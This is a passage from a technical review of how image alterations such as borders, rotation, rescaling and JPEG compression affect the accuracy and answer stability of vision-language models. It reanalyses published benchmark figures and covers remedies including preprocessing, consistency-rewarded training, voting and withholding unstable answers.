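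The software may have enlarged each picture and then cropped it back to its original size. If so, 44% of the picture's area would remain at a factor of 1.5, 11% at a factor of 3, and 1/36, or about 3%, at a factor of 6. This would explain why the accuracy loss grew steeply and why it was similar for models that handle resolution differently. The largest factor removed about 66% of the accuracy that pictures add on MMBench. A small central piece could plausibly preserve the rest, since a patch of fur or sand still gives some evidence of what the whole picture shows.

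Two other explanations fit less well:

- The software may have shrunk each picture to a sixth of its size and then enlarged it again. That would leave roughly as much detail as shrinking to 15%, which cost only 5 to 10 points.
- The enlarged files may have been too big for the models to handle well. A factor of 6 gives 36 times as many pixels, which could matter for Qwen3-VL, but Gemma's fixed input size should protect it.

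It is still unclear whether the enlarged pictures were also cropped. The list of settings gives only the three resizing factors and the word "interpolation", not the final picture size. Running the released code on one photograph would settle this, because a crop would be obvious in the output. Until someone checks, the 26- to 34-point loss isn't good evidence that enlargement itself lowers accuracy.

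The answer also affects whether resampling and geometric changes cause most of the large drops in accuracy. On MMBench, accuracy falls by more than 10 points in 58 combinations of model and setting. Saxena and colleagues attribute 38 of these (65.5%) to resampling and geometric changes, including 18 to enlargement. Without enlargement, these changes would account for 20 of the remaining 40 cases, or half.

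On MMMU-Pro, enlarging the pictures by a factor of 6 lowered Qwen3-VL-4B's score by 7.4 points. The original pictures had added 7.1 points, so the model did slightly worse with the enlarged pictures than with none. Saxena and colleagues call this setting adversarial for the model for that reason, but the difference is less than two questions out of 532 and could easily be chance.

### Limits on the cost of borders and rotation

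Saxena and colleagues list the five most harmful changes for each model at each strength, but they don't give the loss for each border and rotation separately. No border or rotation appears in these lists for MMBench, so none can have lowered a model's accuracy more than the fifth change on its list.

| Strength | Border | Rotation | Largest possible loss on MMBench, depending on the model |
|---|---|---|---|
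| Mild | 10 pixels | 5° | up to 2.8 points |
| Medium | 30 pixels | 15° | 4.1 to 7.3 points |
| Strong | 60 pixels | 30° | 5.7 to 12.7 points |

The limits for the mild settings rule out a serious average loss of accuracy from a thin border or a slight tilt. The limits for the strong settings are too loose to be very informative. A 60-pixel border could have had no effect on accuracy, or it could have lowered InternVL3.5-8B's accuracy by more than 12 points. None of these limits applies to the number of changed answers.

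Rotation does appear in some of the MMMU-Pro lists. A five-degree turn lowered InternVL3.5-8B's accuracy by 2.8 points, or about 15 questions, and a 30-degree turn lowered Molmo2-8B's by 3.4 points. Many MMMU-Pro pictures are diagrams, tables or sheet music, where small symbols matter more than in most photographs, so even a slight tilt may make some of them harder to read.

### Model size

Within each family, larger models lost slightly less accuracy on MMBench. For each tenfold increase in model size, the average loss was 0.4 points smaller for Qwen3-VL, 1.0 for Molmo2 and 1.4 for InternVL3.5. Each estimate comes from only two or three models, so at best it shows the direction of the trend.

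On MMMU-Pro, the larger Qwen3-VL models lost more accuracy, about 3 points more for a tenfold increase in size. They aren't necessarily more fragile, because a model that gets little help from the images can't lose much accuracy when the images are degraded. Qwen3-VL-4B got very little help from them.

Of the 133 settings, 74% raised Qwen3-VL-4B's score on MMMU-Pro. It would be strange if so many kinds of damage really helped. All 133 comparisons use the same clean score, so they are not independent. If the model happened to do a little worse than usual on the clean pictures, most changes would appear to improve its accuracy.

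### How mild compression can reorder a ranking

JPEG compression can change which model scores highest, even though it lowers accuracy so little. Feng, Lian and colleagues (2025) found this in *Visually Prompted Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Fragile*. They gave nine models photographs with two marked points and asked which point was closer to the camera. They used the default JPEG setting and qualities 70, 80 and 90, which look practically the same to a person.

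The models' ranks changed considerably between these settings, even for commercial models such as Gemini 2.5 Pro. On MME, which tests more general knowledge and recognition, only one pair of models swapped ranks. Feng and colleagues suggest that judging depth requires finer visual detail, so small pixel changes affect it more.

The small number of questions could explain much of the effect more simply. The depth scores reported elsewhere in the study are all consistent with a test of 85 questions. With the usual markers, Llama 4 Scout got 76 right, and the next five models got 66, 66, 65, 65 and 64. Two changed answers can therefore move a model from joint second to joint fifth.

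This is compatible with the small losses Saxena and colleagues found. At quality 20, most of their models went from right to wrong on 1% to 2% of questions, which would be one or two questions out of 85. Qualities of 70 and above should do less damage, but when models are this close, even one changed answer can alter their order, so a small change in accuracy can cause a large shift in rank.

Feng and colleagues give only ranks for the compression test, so it is unclear how many answers changed. Four of the nine models are commercial services, which can give different answers to the same file. Sending the same files again would show how much the ranking changes without any change in compression.

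Their own sampling experiment shows that such rankings can be unstable even when the pictures are unaltered. They drew 1,000 random sets of 100 questions from a larger collection of depth questions and ranked the models on each. The order changed substantially from set to set. Scores on MME varied less between sets of the same size. This is partly expected, because scores near 50% vary more than scores near 100%. With 100 questions, the standard error is 5 points for a model that gets half of them right and 3 points for one that gets 90% right.

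Depth questions may still be more sensitive to compression than ordinary ones, because their usual marker is a small red circle with a label, and JPEG can smear thin red lines. Models do react to the markers' appearance. When Feng and colleagues replaced the circles with squares, which a person would find equally easy to read, InternVL3-8B fell from 65 right answers to 54, and from joint fourth place to eighth.

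Ranks can also make a trivial improvement look important. With larger label text, InternVL3-8B got 66 answers right instead of 65. It moved up to joint third place, ahead of Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had dropped from 66 to 65.

Feng and colleagues recommend using lossless files, or at least the same JPEG quality for every model, and treating models as tied when their confidence intervals overlap substantially. For a model that answers 66 of 85 questions correctly, the 95% Wilson interval is about 68% to 85%, which includes the scores of every model from second to eighth place. So 85 questions are too few to rank these models reliably at any JPEG quality.

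## Does a stable answer show that the model used the image?

A model that always answers "yes" has a flip rate of 0% without using the image. LLaVA-OneVision-0.5B, a very small open model, was the most stable of eight models that Wani and colleagues tested on SeedBench. Its answer flipped at least once on 19.9% of images. But it got 33.0% of the questions right, and guessing among four options would get about 25%.

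A tester therefore has to read the flip rate alongside accuracy and the results for crops that remove the target. Accuracy isn't enough because some answers are stable and right even without the image. In *Conviction Without Evidence*, Felizzi, Causio and colleagues (2026) used 60 questions from the Italian state examination for doctors, all meant to require a medical image such as an X-ray. On 38 of them, an unnamed leading model gave the right answer in all ten runs with the image and all ten without it. The written description of the patient was apparently enough. These answers would probably pass any test that adds borders or rotates the image slightly.

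Felizzi and colleagues then tested whether the model would keep its answer more often if it had received the real image instead of a blank white one. When they asked in Italian whether it was sure, it changed its answer on 62.5% of questions with the real image and 51.8% with the blank one. The comparison covered only 56 questions, so the difference could be chance, but there is no sign that the model kept answers based on the image more often. The model pointed out the missing image on 35 of the 60 questions but still gave a confident answer to 29 of those. In a simpler test, Lan and colleagues removed the picture from yes/no questions, and five open models chose "unknown" 0% of the time.

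Stability under image changes is as hard to interpret as stability under verbal challenges. On MMMU-Pro, Saxena and colleagues found that their 133 image changes turned an average of 2.4% of Qwen3-VL-4B's answers and 2.9% of InternVL3.5-14B's from right to wrong. That is about 7.5% and 7.0% of the questions each model got right on clean images. By this measure the two models are almost equally stable, but removing the image lowered Qwen's accuracy by 7.1 points and InternVL's by 15.1, so the images helped InternVL about twice as much.

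### Are stable answers more often right?

Stability does predict correctness. Qwen2.5-VL-7B answered 78.7% of the NaturalBench questions correctly, according to Rosenfeld and colleagues. Its answer stayed the same under every visual change for 71% of the samples, and 88% of those answers were right. If u is its accuracy on the other 29%, then

0.71 × 0.88 + 0.29 × u = 0.787, so u ≈ 0.56.

The questions have two possible answers, so 56% is only slightly better than guessing. The table below gives the same calculation for other kinds of change. The last column can be calculated from the other columns and the overall accuracy.

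| Answer unchanged under | Share of samples | Accuracy on these | Accuracy on the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewording the question | 67% | 85% | 66% |
| Translating the question | 61% | 87% | 66% |
| Visual changes | 71% | 88% | 56% |
| Visual changes and rewording | 55% | 89% | 66% |
| All three | 43% | 91% | 69% |

Someone who accepts every visually stable answer and checks the rest by hand would check 29% of the answers and find about 60% of the errors. They would miss the other 40% because those wrong answers are visually stable. Requiring stability under all three kinds of change would cut the missed errors to about 18%, but more than half of the answers would then need checking.

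The 71% is hard to reconcile with another figure in the same study. Rosenfeld and colleagues also report that this model's answer changed at least once on 36% of NaturalBench images, which leaves 64% stable. They don't explain the difference. If 64% were stable, accuracy on the unstable samples would be about 62% instead of 56%, still far below 88%.

NaturalBench also provides an upper limit on how many stable answers a model gave without using the image, because it pairs each question with two images that have different right answers. A model that ignores the image gives the same answer for both images and all their variants, so both answers count as stable and exactly one is wrong. Since 12% of the stable answers were wrong, at most 24% can have come from ignoring the image. The medical examination questions have no such pairs, so a high score on them doesn't provide a similar limit.

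### Does stability add anything to confidence?

Confidence probably explains much of the link between stability and correctness, since its correlation with visual stability was 0.76. A tester who can see the model's probabilities may therefore learn little more from making 27 variants. Stability under rewording was less closely tied to confidence, with a correlation of only 0.28.

Rosenfeld and colleagues also tested whether confidence explains why the same samples tend to be unstable under both visual and language changes. They measured the mutual information between the two kinds of instability, which is how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. It fell to 27.6% of its original value once they took confidence into account, so confidence accounts for most of the connection, but some samples seem to be unstable for other reasons.

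Stability is more useful when a service doesn't provide its probabilities or provides unreliable ones. Rosenfeld and colleagues trained a simple classifier to predict whether Gemini 2.0 Flash would answer a question correctly, based on whether smaller open models kept their answers to the same question under each type of change. The classifier identified 40% of Gemini's correct answers, and 92% of the answers it selected were correct. Selecting answers by Gemini's own confidence identified only 21% of the correct answers at the same precision. Loosening the confidence threshold to identify 40% lowered precision to 87%.

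Gemini got 82% of the questions right overall. Out of 1,000 answers, the classifier would therefore select about 357, of which about 29 would be wrong. A random selection of the same size would contain about 64 wrong answers. The improvement is useful, but it comes from a single set of questions and an older model.

The classifier has no information about how Gemini reached its answer, so it can't show that Gemini used the image. It finds questions that many models answer easily. A question can be easy because the object is large and clear, or because the wording reveals the answer. NaturalBench's paired images largely rule out the second explanation, but many other question sets don't rule it out.

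### What changes inside the model when the answer stays the same?

Wani and colleagues looked for changes inside models that the answers alone would not reveal. They used embeddings, which are the lists of numbers a network uses to represent its input and the text it writes. In their main comparison, the model received the question and its options but could answer in its own words. They averaged the embeddings of the words in its answer, taken from the last layer of the language model. Then they compared the average u for the clean image with the average v for a variant, using the cosine distance:

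distance = 1 − (u · v) / (|u| |v|).

The distance is zero if the two lists point in the same direction, even if their magnitudes differ. A value such as 0.01 means little by itself, because the same prompt can produce similar embeddings for unrelated images. Wani and colleagues therefore measured the distance between randomly chosen, unrelated images, which averaged 0.228 for Qwen3-VL-2B. If adding a border moved the embedding that far, the bordered copy would be as far from the original as an unrelated image typically is.

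The table below shows the average distance for each change as a percentage of the distance between unrelated images.

| Change | Qwen3-VL-2B | Gemma 3 4B | Gemma 3 12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Border or crop | 5% | 11% | 10% |
| Shrunk and padded | 6% | 13% | 13% |
| Rotated by 30° | 9% | 20% | 18% |
| Printed "Answer is ..." | 78% | 18% | 21% |

Borders and crops moved the embeddings only a small part of the way towards an unrelated picture. Neither Gemma model came close to the 78% for printed answers. When the picture contained a printed answer, Gemma 3 4B changed about as many answers as Qwen3-VL-2B (20.3% and 19.2%), although its embedding moved much less. The distance an embedding moves is therefore a poor guide to how often different models change their answers.

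Some of the 78% may reflect a change of wording. If the model wrote "B" for one copy and "a red car" for the other, its embedding could move a long way even if both replies meant the same option. The distance for printed answers fell from 0.180 when the model could answer freely to 0.037 when the prompt told it to select one of the options. For borders and crops, the distance hardly changed, from 0.009 to 0.007. This suggests that wording played a part, but unrelated pictures may also have more similar embeddings under the stricter prompt. The averages also include variants on which the answer flipped, not only those on which it stayed the same.

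### Is movement without a flip a fault?

A good model's embeddings should change somewhat when a picture gains a border, since otherwise the model couldn't answer "Does this picture have a black border?" Wani and colleagues, however, treat a large change in the embeddings as hidden instability when the answer stays the same.

Whether the movement matters depends on its direction. A language model typically scores each possible next token with a weighted sum of the numbers in its final embedding. In simplified form, the difference between "yes" and "no" is then also a weighted sum:

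log p(yes) − log p(no) = w₁e₁ + w₂e₂ + ...,

where the e's are the numbers in the embedding and the w's are fixed weights. Suppose the embedding has only two numbers and the weights are 0 and 1. Moving from (10, 1) to (6, 1) covers a distance of 4 and leaves the difference at 1. Moving from (10, 1) to (10, −1) covers only half that distance but changes the answer from "yes" to "no".

The margin is therefore a better sign than the distance that an answer is at risk of changing. If the margin shrinks, another small change could easily flip the answer. Even a large movement is probably harmless for that question if the margin stays the same.

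Some evidence links flipped answers to larger changes inside the model. For hundreds of samples, Rosenfeld and colleagues compared a variant that changed the answer with one that didn't, and measured how far each moved the activations, the numbers that each layer of the network passes on. On average, the variants that changed the answer moved the activations at least as far at every layer. For visual changes, the gap narrowed in the last layers, which surprised the researchers because the outputs differed. One possible reason is that a small movement in the right direction is enough to change the answer. The two variants could be of different kinds, such as a rotation and a 4-pixel shift, so some of the gap may come from the strength of the change. Comparing variants of the same kind would remove this problem.

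Wani and colleagues also measured how much neighbouring visual tokens differ, by summing the squared differences between them. They report that this sum generally changes more when the answer flips. For Qwen3-VL-2B, however, rotation lowered the sum by an average of 72.7 across all variants and 66.8 across those that flipped the answer, with standard deviations of about 100. That difference is too small for a tester to tell which rotated pictures flipped the answer.

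### Are larger models more stable?

Larger models are usually more accurate, but they aren't reliably more stable. The table below gives the results from Wani and colleagues on SeedBench.

| Model | Accuracy on clean images | Images with at least one flip |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 61.7% | 37.6% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 65.4% | 47.6% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 65.7% | 39.7% |
| LLaVA-OneVision-0.5B | 33.0% | 19.9% |
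| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 55.9% | 25.5% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 47.0% | 47.1% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 53.0% | 67.1% |

On MMMU, the question set that MMMU-Pro is based on, the smallest model in each family was again the most stable. Qwen3-VL-2B had at least one flip on 45.3% of images, compared with 70.5% for the 4B version and 61.2% for the 8B version. Wani and colleagues suggest that larger models have sharper but more fragile boundaries between answers.

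Scoring options by their probability instead of reading written answers may explain part of the pattern. This method made Qwen3-VL-32B, which the table leaves out, look implausibly inaccurate, and it may also misrepresent other models in less obvious ways. Printed answers also contribute to the totals. They flipped 27.0% of Qwen3-VL-4B's answers, compared with 19.2% for the 2B version and 19.6% for the 8B version, which may explain some of the 4B version's higher total. The larger Gemma 3 model also flipped more often under borders, shifts and rotations.

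Comparisons between model families are less reliable. A 16-pixel border takes up a different share of the model's input depending on how the software resizes the picture, so Wani and colleagues compare only the order of the changes across families, not their sizes. Six more variants per image, with random characters or empty boxes, may also inflate the Gemma totals. Neither problem explains why Gemma 3 12B was less stable than Gemma 3 4B.

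Other tests show no consistent effect of size. On NaturalBench, where Rosenfeld and colleagues compared written answers, the larger Qwen2.5-VL model was the more stable one, with flips on 36% of images compared with 52% for the smaller model. Saxena and colleagues found mixed results when they measured how often answers went from right to wrong, averaged over all their changes:

| Model family and sizes | MMBench | MMMU-Pro |
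|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL 4B, 8B, 30B | 3.7%, 4.5%, 3.7% | 2.4%, 3.6%, 4.2% |
| InternVL3.5 4B, 8B, 14B | 5.1%, 5.3%, 4.5% | 3.4%, 3.9%, 2.9% |
| Molmo2 4B, 8B | 3.6%, 3.2% | 2.8%, 2.5% |

These rates omit flips from wrong to right and from one wrong answer to another, so they don't contradict the results on SeedBench. Larger models also tend to start with more right answers, so more can become wrong. That doesn't fully explain the increase for Qwen3-VL on MMMU-Pro, where about 10% of the 30B model's right answers became wrong, compared with about 7.5% of the 4B model's. "Larger" is also ambiguous here, because the 30B model uses only about 3 billion of its parameters for each token.

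### Why altered pictures led to more "no" answers

Altering an image can reduce one kind of error while increasing another on POPE, a benchmark that asks whether an object is present. Wani and colleagues tested Qwen3-VL-2B and Qwen3-VL-8B on the adversarial version, in which the absent objects are ones that often appear alongside those in the picture. Rotation and rescaling mainly made the models miss objects that were present. Some changes also corrected false positives, where a model had reported an object that wasn't there.

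To see how this affects the scores, suppose a test has 500 questions about objects that are present and 500 about objects that are absent.

| | Clean images | Rotated images |
|---|---|---|
| "Yes" when the object is present | 450 | 420 |
| "Yes" when the object is absent | 40 | 30 |
| Accuracy | 91% | 89% |

With rotation, false positives fall by a quarter, but the model misses 80 real objects instead of 50 and its overall accuracy drops. A report that counted only false positives would make rotation look like an improvement, and would give a perfect score to a model that always answered "no".

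Not every change makes a model more cautious, since text overlays and crops more often had the opposite effect.

The models almost always answered "no" for a blank image, so Wani and colleagues infer that the false positives came from fragile visual features, not from a habit of answering "yes". For example, a kitchen counter might lead a model to report a toaster, and a slight change to the counter's appearance might remove the false answer. The blank image is an imperfect comparison, however, because it plainly contains no toaster and "no" is the right answer. The model might guess differently if given a picture too blurred to make out.

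A stable "no" is therefore weak evidence that one of these models used the photograph, because the model would probably also answer "no" for a blank image. A stable "yes" is stronger evidence, since something in the photograph must have kept the model from answering "no". That could be the counter rather than the toaster, so the tester has to remove the toaster and leave the counter in view to find out which one the answer depended on.

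## What makes answers more stable?

An operator can make a model's answers more stable by standardising the pictures it receives, training it on altered pictures, combining its answers to several versions of the same picture, or withholding answers that differ between versions. Only training makes the model itself less sensitive to alterations. Combining or withholding answers requires several model calls per question.

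### Standardising the picture

Before a model receives a phone photograph, software can use the photograph's orientation tag to turn it upright. It should then delete the tag, or another program may turn the picture again. If there is no tag, a small program can estimate the orientation from the picture itself. In the rotation test by Shin and colleagues, this restored almost all of GPT-5.1's accuracy.

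Next, the software can trim blank borders by deleting outer rows and columns in which every pixel has the same colour. Trimming a 50-pixel black border from a losslessly saved copy restores the original photograph exactly, so the model should give the same answer apart from run-to-run variation. Trimming a JPEG copy restores the photograph only approximately. The border's pixels may differ slightly in colour, so the software has to tolerate small differences. JPEG also compresses images in 8-by-8-pixel blocks, and because 50 is not a multiple of 8, some blocks contain both border and photograph, which compression can smear together.

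The software has to trim every picture by the same rule, including those without an added border. If a photograph has a strip of pure black sky along the top, trimming a black-bordered copy removes the sky along with the border, so the two versions match only if the software also trims the original. It should repeat the step until no uniform edge remains, since a white border may surround a film still that already has black bars.

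Trimming destroys information when the blank area matters to the question. On a title page, it can move the title from the middle of the page to the top edge. A shoe photographed against plain white fills the frame after trimming, which changes the answer to "Does the shoe take up most of the picture?" If the software is set to ignore large colour differences, it may also delete a faint pencil note in a margin. A cautious rule would trim only narrow borders, and would leave the image untrimmed if the question is about the page, the frame or positions within it.

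Finally, the software can resize every picture with the same averaging filter, to a size that the model accepts unchanged, and save it in a lossless format. On the standard tier for Claude, a photograph of 1092 by 1092 pixels divides exactly into 28-pixel cells and uses 1,521 tokens, so the service neither shrinks nor pads it.

None of this restores lost detail. If a platform shrinks a forwarded photograph to 720 pixels wide, the copy stays less sharp than the original. A service could shrink every picture to that width to make the two more alike, but it would then give worse answers about small text.

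### Training the model

The usual way to make a network ignore a change is augmentation, which means adding altered copies of the training pictures while keeping the original answers. Saxena and colleagues recommend training with heavy resampling, wavy distortion, mirroring and blur, but didn't test this. Mirroring needs care because it reverses writing and changes the right answer to questions about left and right.

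Augmentation normally rewards the model for each copy separately, so a right answer on the original earns credit even if the model fails on the altered copy. *Consistency as Inductive Bias* (Zou, Deng and colleagues, 2026) added a reward for getting both right. It started from GRPO, a common form of reinforcement learning in which the model writes several answers to each training question, software marks them, and training makes answers with above-average marks more likely.

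Zou and colleagues had the model write two answers about the original picture and two about a rotated copy, then paired them. In each pair,

reward for an answer = 1 if it is right + 0.5 if both answers in the pair are right and agree.

Suppose both answers in the first pair are right, but in the second pair the model is right about the original image and wrong about the rotated one. The rewards are 1.5, 1.5, 1 and 0, which average 1. Training therefore reinforces both answers in the first pair, whose rewards are above average, but not the right answer in the second. Without the bonus, the rewards would be 1, 1, 1 and 0, and training would reinforce all three right answers equally.

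The bonus requires correct answers because a model can also be consistent by repeating the same mistake. The researchers removed questions with words such as "left", "top" or "clockwise" from the paired training, leaving about 7,000 of the 8,082. The method generates no more answers than ordinary GRPO, but it requires access to the model's weights.

To measure stability, Zou and colleagues compared answers on 754 geometry pictures and their rotated copies.

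| Model and training | Right to wrong | Wrong to right | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B, no further training | 78 | 57 | 135 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B, ordinary GRPO | 65 | 55 | 120 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B, GRPO with bonus | 43 | 51 | 94 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B, no further training | 58 | 46 | 104 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B, ordinary GRPO | 48 | 43 | 91 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B, GRPO with bonus | 22 | 35 | 57 |

Compared with ordinary GRPO, the bonus reduced these changes by 22% for the first model and 37% for the second. Most of the reduction was in changes from right to wrong. The totals leave out changes from one wrong answer to another, so the full flip rates are probably higher.

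The effect on accuracy is less clear. Qwen2.5-VL-7B's average score over several question sets was 54.9 with ordinary GRPO, 55.4 with rotated pictures but no bonus, and 57.5 with a bonus of 0.5. Bonuses of 0.3 and 0.7 gave 56.4 and 56.1, so some of the lead at 0.5 may be due to chance. Part of the gain also came from avoiding a drop on general picture questions. Ordinary GRPO lowered the model's score on these from 71.8 to 67.8, while training with the bonus raised it slightly, to 72.3.

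This stability test used rotation, the same change used in training, so it doesn't show whether borders or compression would also flip fewer answers after this training. They may not, since Azulay and Weiss found that training on shifted pictures helped only with pictures like the training ones. An operator who trains on rotation should therefore test other changes before claiming a general improvement.

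Another approach is to redesign the network's layers. The blurring filters tested by Zhang and the redesigned encoder of Michaeli and Soudry both made image classifiers less sensitive to small shifts. In a vision-language model, however, the encoder is only the first stage. Qiu and colleagues report that the encoder of Qwen2.5-VL-7B appears to recognise rotated copies as the same picture, but that the full model loses this ability once the language model is attached. Zou and colleagues point out that the language model receives the visual tokens as a sequence with position codes, a design that does not guarantee the same answer after a rotation or a change of scale. A more stable encoder may therefore not be enough. Adding one to an existing model would also take a lot of retraining, because the other parts have learned to work with the old encoder.

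### Combining answers from several copies

An operator who can't retrain the model can ask the same question about several mildly altered copies and take the most common answer. Suppose the model gets a yes/no question wrong 8% of the time on each copy, and its errors are independent. A majority of three is wrong if two or three of the answers are:

3 × 0.08² × 0.92 + 0.08³ ≈ 1.8%.

In practice, errors cluster on the same pictures, so voting helps much less. If errors on copies of the same picture have a correlation of 0.5, and we use the same beta distribution as we did for flips, the majority would still be wrong about 7.0% of the time. If the model makes the same mistake on every copy, voting doesn't help at all.

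The border and crop results from Wani and colleagues leave little room for voting to improve accuracy. Suppose a vote includes the clean picture and its eight altered copies, and a new answer needs five of the nine votes to win. Only 642 copies changed a wrong answer to a right one, so voting could correct the answers for at most 642/5, or 128, of about 3,490 pictures. Since 725 copies changed a right answer to a wrong one, voting could also introduce up to 145 new errors.

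Voting may do more for stability than for accuracy. Suppose each copy of a picture independently gets "yes" with probability 0.8. Two single answers then differ 32% of the time, but two majority votes of nine copies each differ only 4%. If the probability is 0.6, voting reduces the disagreement only from 48% to 39%, so the closest decisions remain unstable.

Averaging probabilities uses more information than counting votes. If a model gives "yes" probabilities of 0.55, 0.55 and 0.10 for three copies of an image, "yes" wins the vote by two to one, but the average is 0.40, so "no" wins. *Efficient Test-Time Scaling for Small Vision-Language Models* (Kaya, Elliott and Papadopoulos, 2025) extends averaging to longer answers. The method averages the next-token probabilities over all copies, adds the most probable token to every copy's text, and repeats. This needs access to the model's probabilities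 at every step.

They tested SmolVLM2-2.2B, a small open model, on 1,000 items from each of nine collections, with eight variants that altered both the picture and the question. The mean score rose from 43.8 to 47.9, while the time per question rose from 1.43 to 2.99 seconds. About half of the total gain came from two collections on which the model had originally scored zero. Scoring zero on so many questions suggests that the model answered in a form the scorer rejected, not that it misread every picture. The other seven collections gained about 2.7 points on average, with results ranging from a loss of 0.4 on text in photographs to gains of 6.7 on yes/no questions and 6.8 on captions.

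Kaya and colleagues also tried voting on the finished answers. On a set of diagram questions, voting lowered the score from 68.5 to 3.6, while averaging raised it to 68.8. A drop this large probably means that the software failed to extract or compare the answers correctly. Before using a vote, an operator should check that the software treats "B", "B." and the full text of option B as the same answer.

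Some of the gain from voting comes from asking several times. Kozodoi, Afolabi and Butler (2026), in *Test-Time Augmentation for LLMs*, separated this from the effect of altering the picture. They gave Claude Haiku 4.5 about 400 questions from MMMU, with randomness switched on. They altered pictures by rotating them up to 3 degrees and changing brightness and contrast by up to 5%.

| Method | Answers combined | Accuracy |
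|---|---|---|
| One answer | 1 | 66.1% |
| Same picture and question repeated | 6 | 67.1% |
| Altered pictures | 6 | 67.6% |
| Reworded questions | 2 | 68.1% |
| Altered pictures and reworded questions | 4 | 65.1% |

Altering the pictures scored half a point higher than plain repetition, a difference of about two questions that could easily be chance. Each method takes six calls instead of one.

Rewording did best, but voting can't explain that gain. Kozodoi and colleagues broke ties at random, so with only two answers, the expected accuracy of a vote is the average accuracy of the two. Either the new wordings were clearer than the originals or the gain was luck. They did find a significant benefit from rewording across six question sets combined, but most of those sets contain only text.

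### Withholding answers that change

A service can also compare the model's answers across the altered copies and give an answer only if they all agree. Otherwise, it says that it can't tell or refers the question to a person. The share of questions it answers is its coverage. Stricter rules usually make the remaining answers more accurate but reduce coverage.

This rule offers a guarantee that voting does not. Suppose the service tests the original photograph with a list of changes that includes a 50-pixel black border, and the model always gives the same answer for the same image. The service releases an answer for the original only if the bordered copy gets the same one. Someone who then submits that bordered copy may get no answer, but can't get a contradictory one. The guarantee doesn't cover borders that are not on the list.

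Adding more tests brings diminishing returns. In the results that Rosenfeld and colleagues reported for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, requiring stability under rewording and translation as well as visual changes raised accuracy from 88% to 91% but cut coverage from 71% to 43%. The extra answers withheld by the stricter rule were therefore right about 83% of the time:

(0.71 × 0.88 − 0.43 × 0.91) / (0.71 − 0.43) ≈ 0.83.

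That is higher than the model's overall accuracy of 78.7%, so most of the extra referrals would be unnecessary.

Whether to refer an answer to a reviewer depends on how much a review costs compared with a mistake. In the same results, about 12% of visually stable answers were wrong, compared with about 44% of unstable ones. If the reviewer is always right, referring an unstable answer is worthwhile when a review costs less than 44% of what a mistake costs, and referring a stable one is worthwhile when it costs less than 12%. These error rates depend on the model and the questions, so an operator has to estimate them on its own pictures.

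Testing all 27 variants takes 28 calls, including one for the clean picture, though a service can stop at the first changed answer. It can also test only a few variants that expose many of the fragile pictures. Either way, it will refuse some types of question more often than others. With only the eight border and crop variants, the rule would withhold answers to SeedBench questions about text two and a half times as often as answers to questions about the whole scene.

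### Does longer reasoning help?

Reasoning before answering can raise accuracy, but it doesn't reliably reduce the damage from altered pictures. Saxena and colleagues tested two sizes of Qwen3-VL with direct answers, with a prompt to reason step by step, and in a separate "Thinking" version that reasons at length. The table gives accuracy on unaltered pictures and the average loss in percentage points over all 133 changes. The losses for direct answers were calculated from the published relative drops.

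| Model | MMBench, clean | Average loss | MMMU-Pro, clean | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4B, direct | 88.4% | 1.9 | 31.5% | −0.5 |
| 4B, step by step | 86.9% | 2.5 | 32.1% | 1.3 |
| 4B, Thinking | 89.3% | 1.8 | 43.5% | 2.5 |
| 8B, direct | 90.2% | 2.5 | 35.2% | 0.5 |
| 8B, step by step | 89.6% | 3.2 | 42.0% | 3.1 |
| 8B, Thinking | 91.1% | 3.0 | 50.0% | 3.8 |

On MMMU-Pro, the Thinking models lost more accuracy than models that answered directly, but they still did much better on altered pictures. The 8B Thinking model averaged about 46% on these pictures, compared with about 35% for direct answers. It is the better choice for someone who cares only about right answers.

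That advantage disappeared under the most harmful changes. On MMMU-Pro, the Thinking models lost up to 19.1 points (4B) and 23.1 points (8B), compared with 7.4 and 9.0 for direct answers. Both of the Thinking models' largest losses came from enlarging the pictures, which may also have cropped them. With the same enlargements, the Thinking models got 24.4% and 26.9% right and the direct models both got about 26.3%, as one would expect if the pictures no longer contained the evidence needed for the reasoning. On MMBench, the Thinking models' largest losses were 29.5 and 30.8 points, slightly more than the 26.3 and 30.2 for direct answers.

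These figures cover accuracy only, so long reasoning could still make flips more common.

Models may also rely less on the image as they write. In *RECAP*, Kang, Luo and colleagues (2026) measured models' attention to the image at each reasoning step. In successful answers, this attention repeatedly rose after stretches of text-based reasoning. Blocking it at these moments lowered accuracy more than blocking it at other, randomly chosen moments, and inserting such moments into failed answers corrected some of them.

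Kang and colleagues then changed GRPO to give more credit to reasoning steps that lead up to the model looking at the image again. On HallusionBench, which tests for answers that the picture doesn't support, Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 66.6% with this change and 62.8% with ordinary GRPO. On the expert questions in MMMU, the scores differed by only 0.2 points. They report that the improvement persists when the pictures are altered, although the method doesn't reward the model for giving the same answer to an original and an altered copy. This suggests that better use of the image can help a model handle changes that its training did not target.
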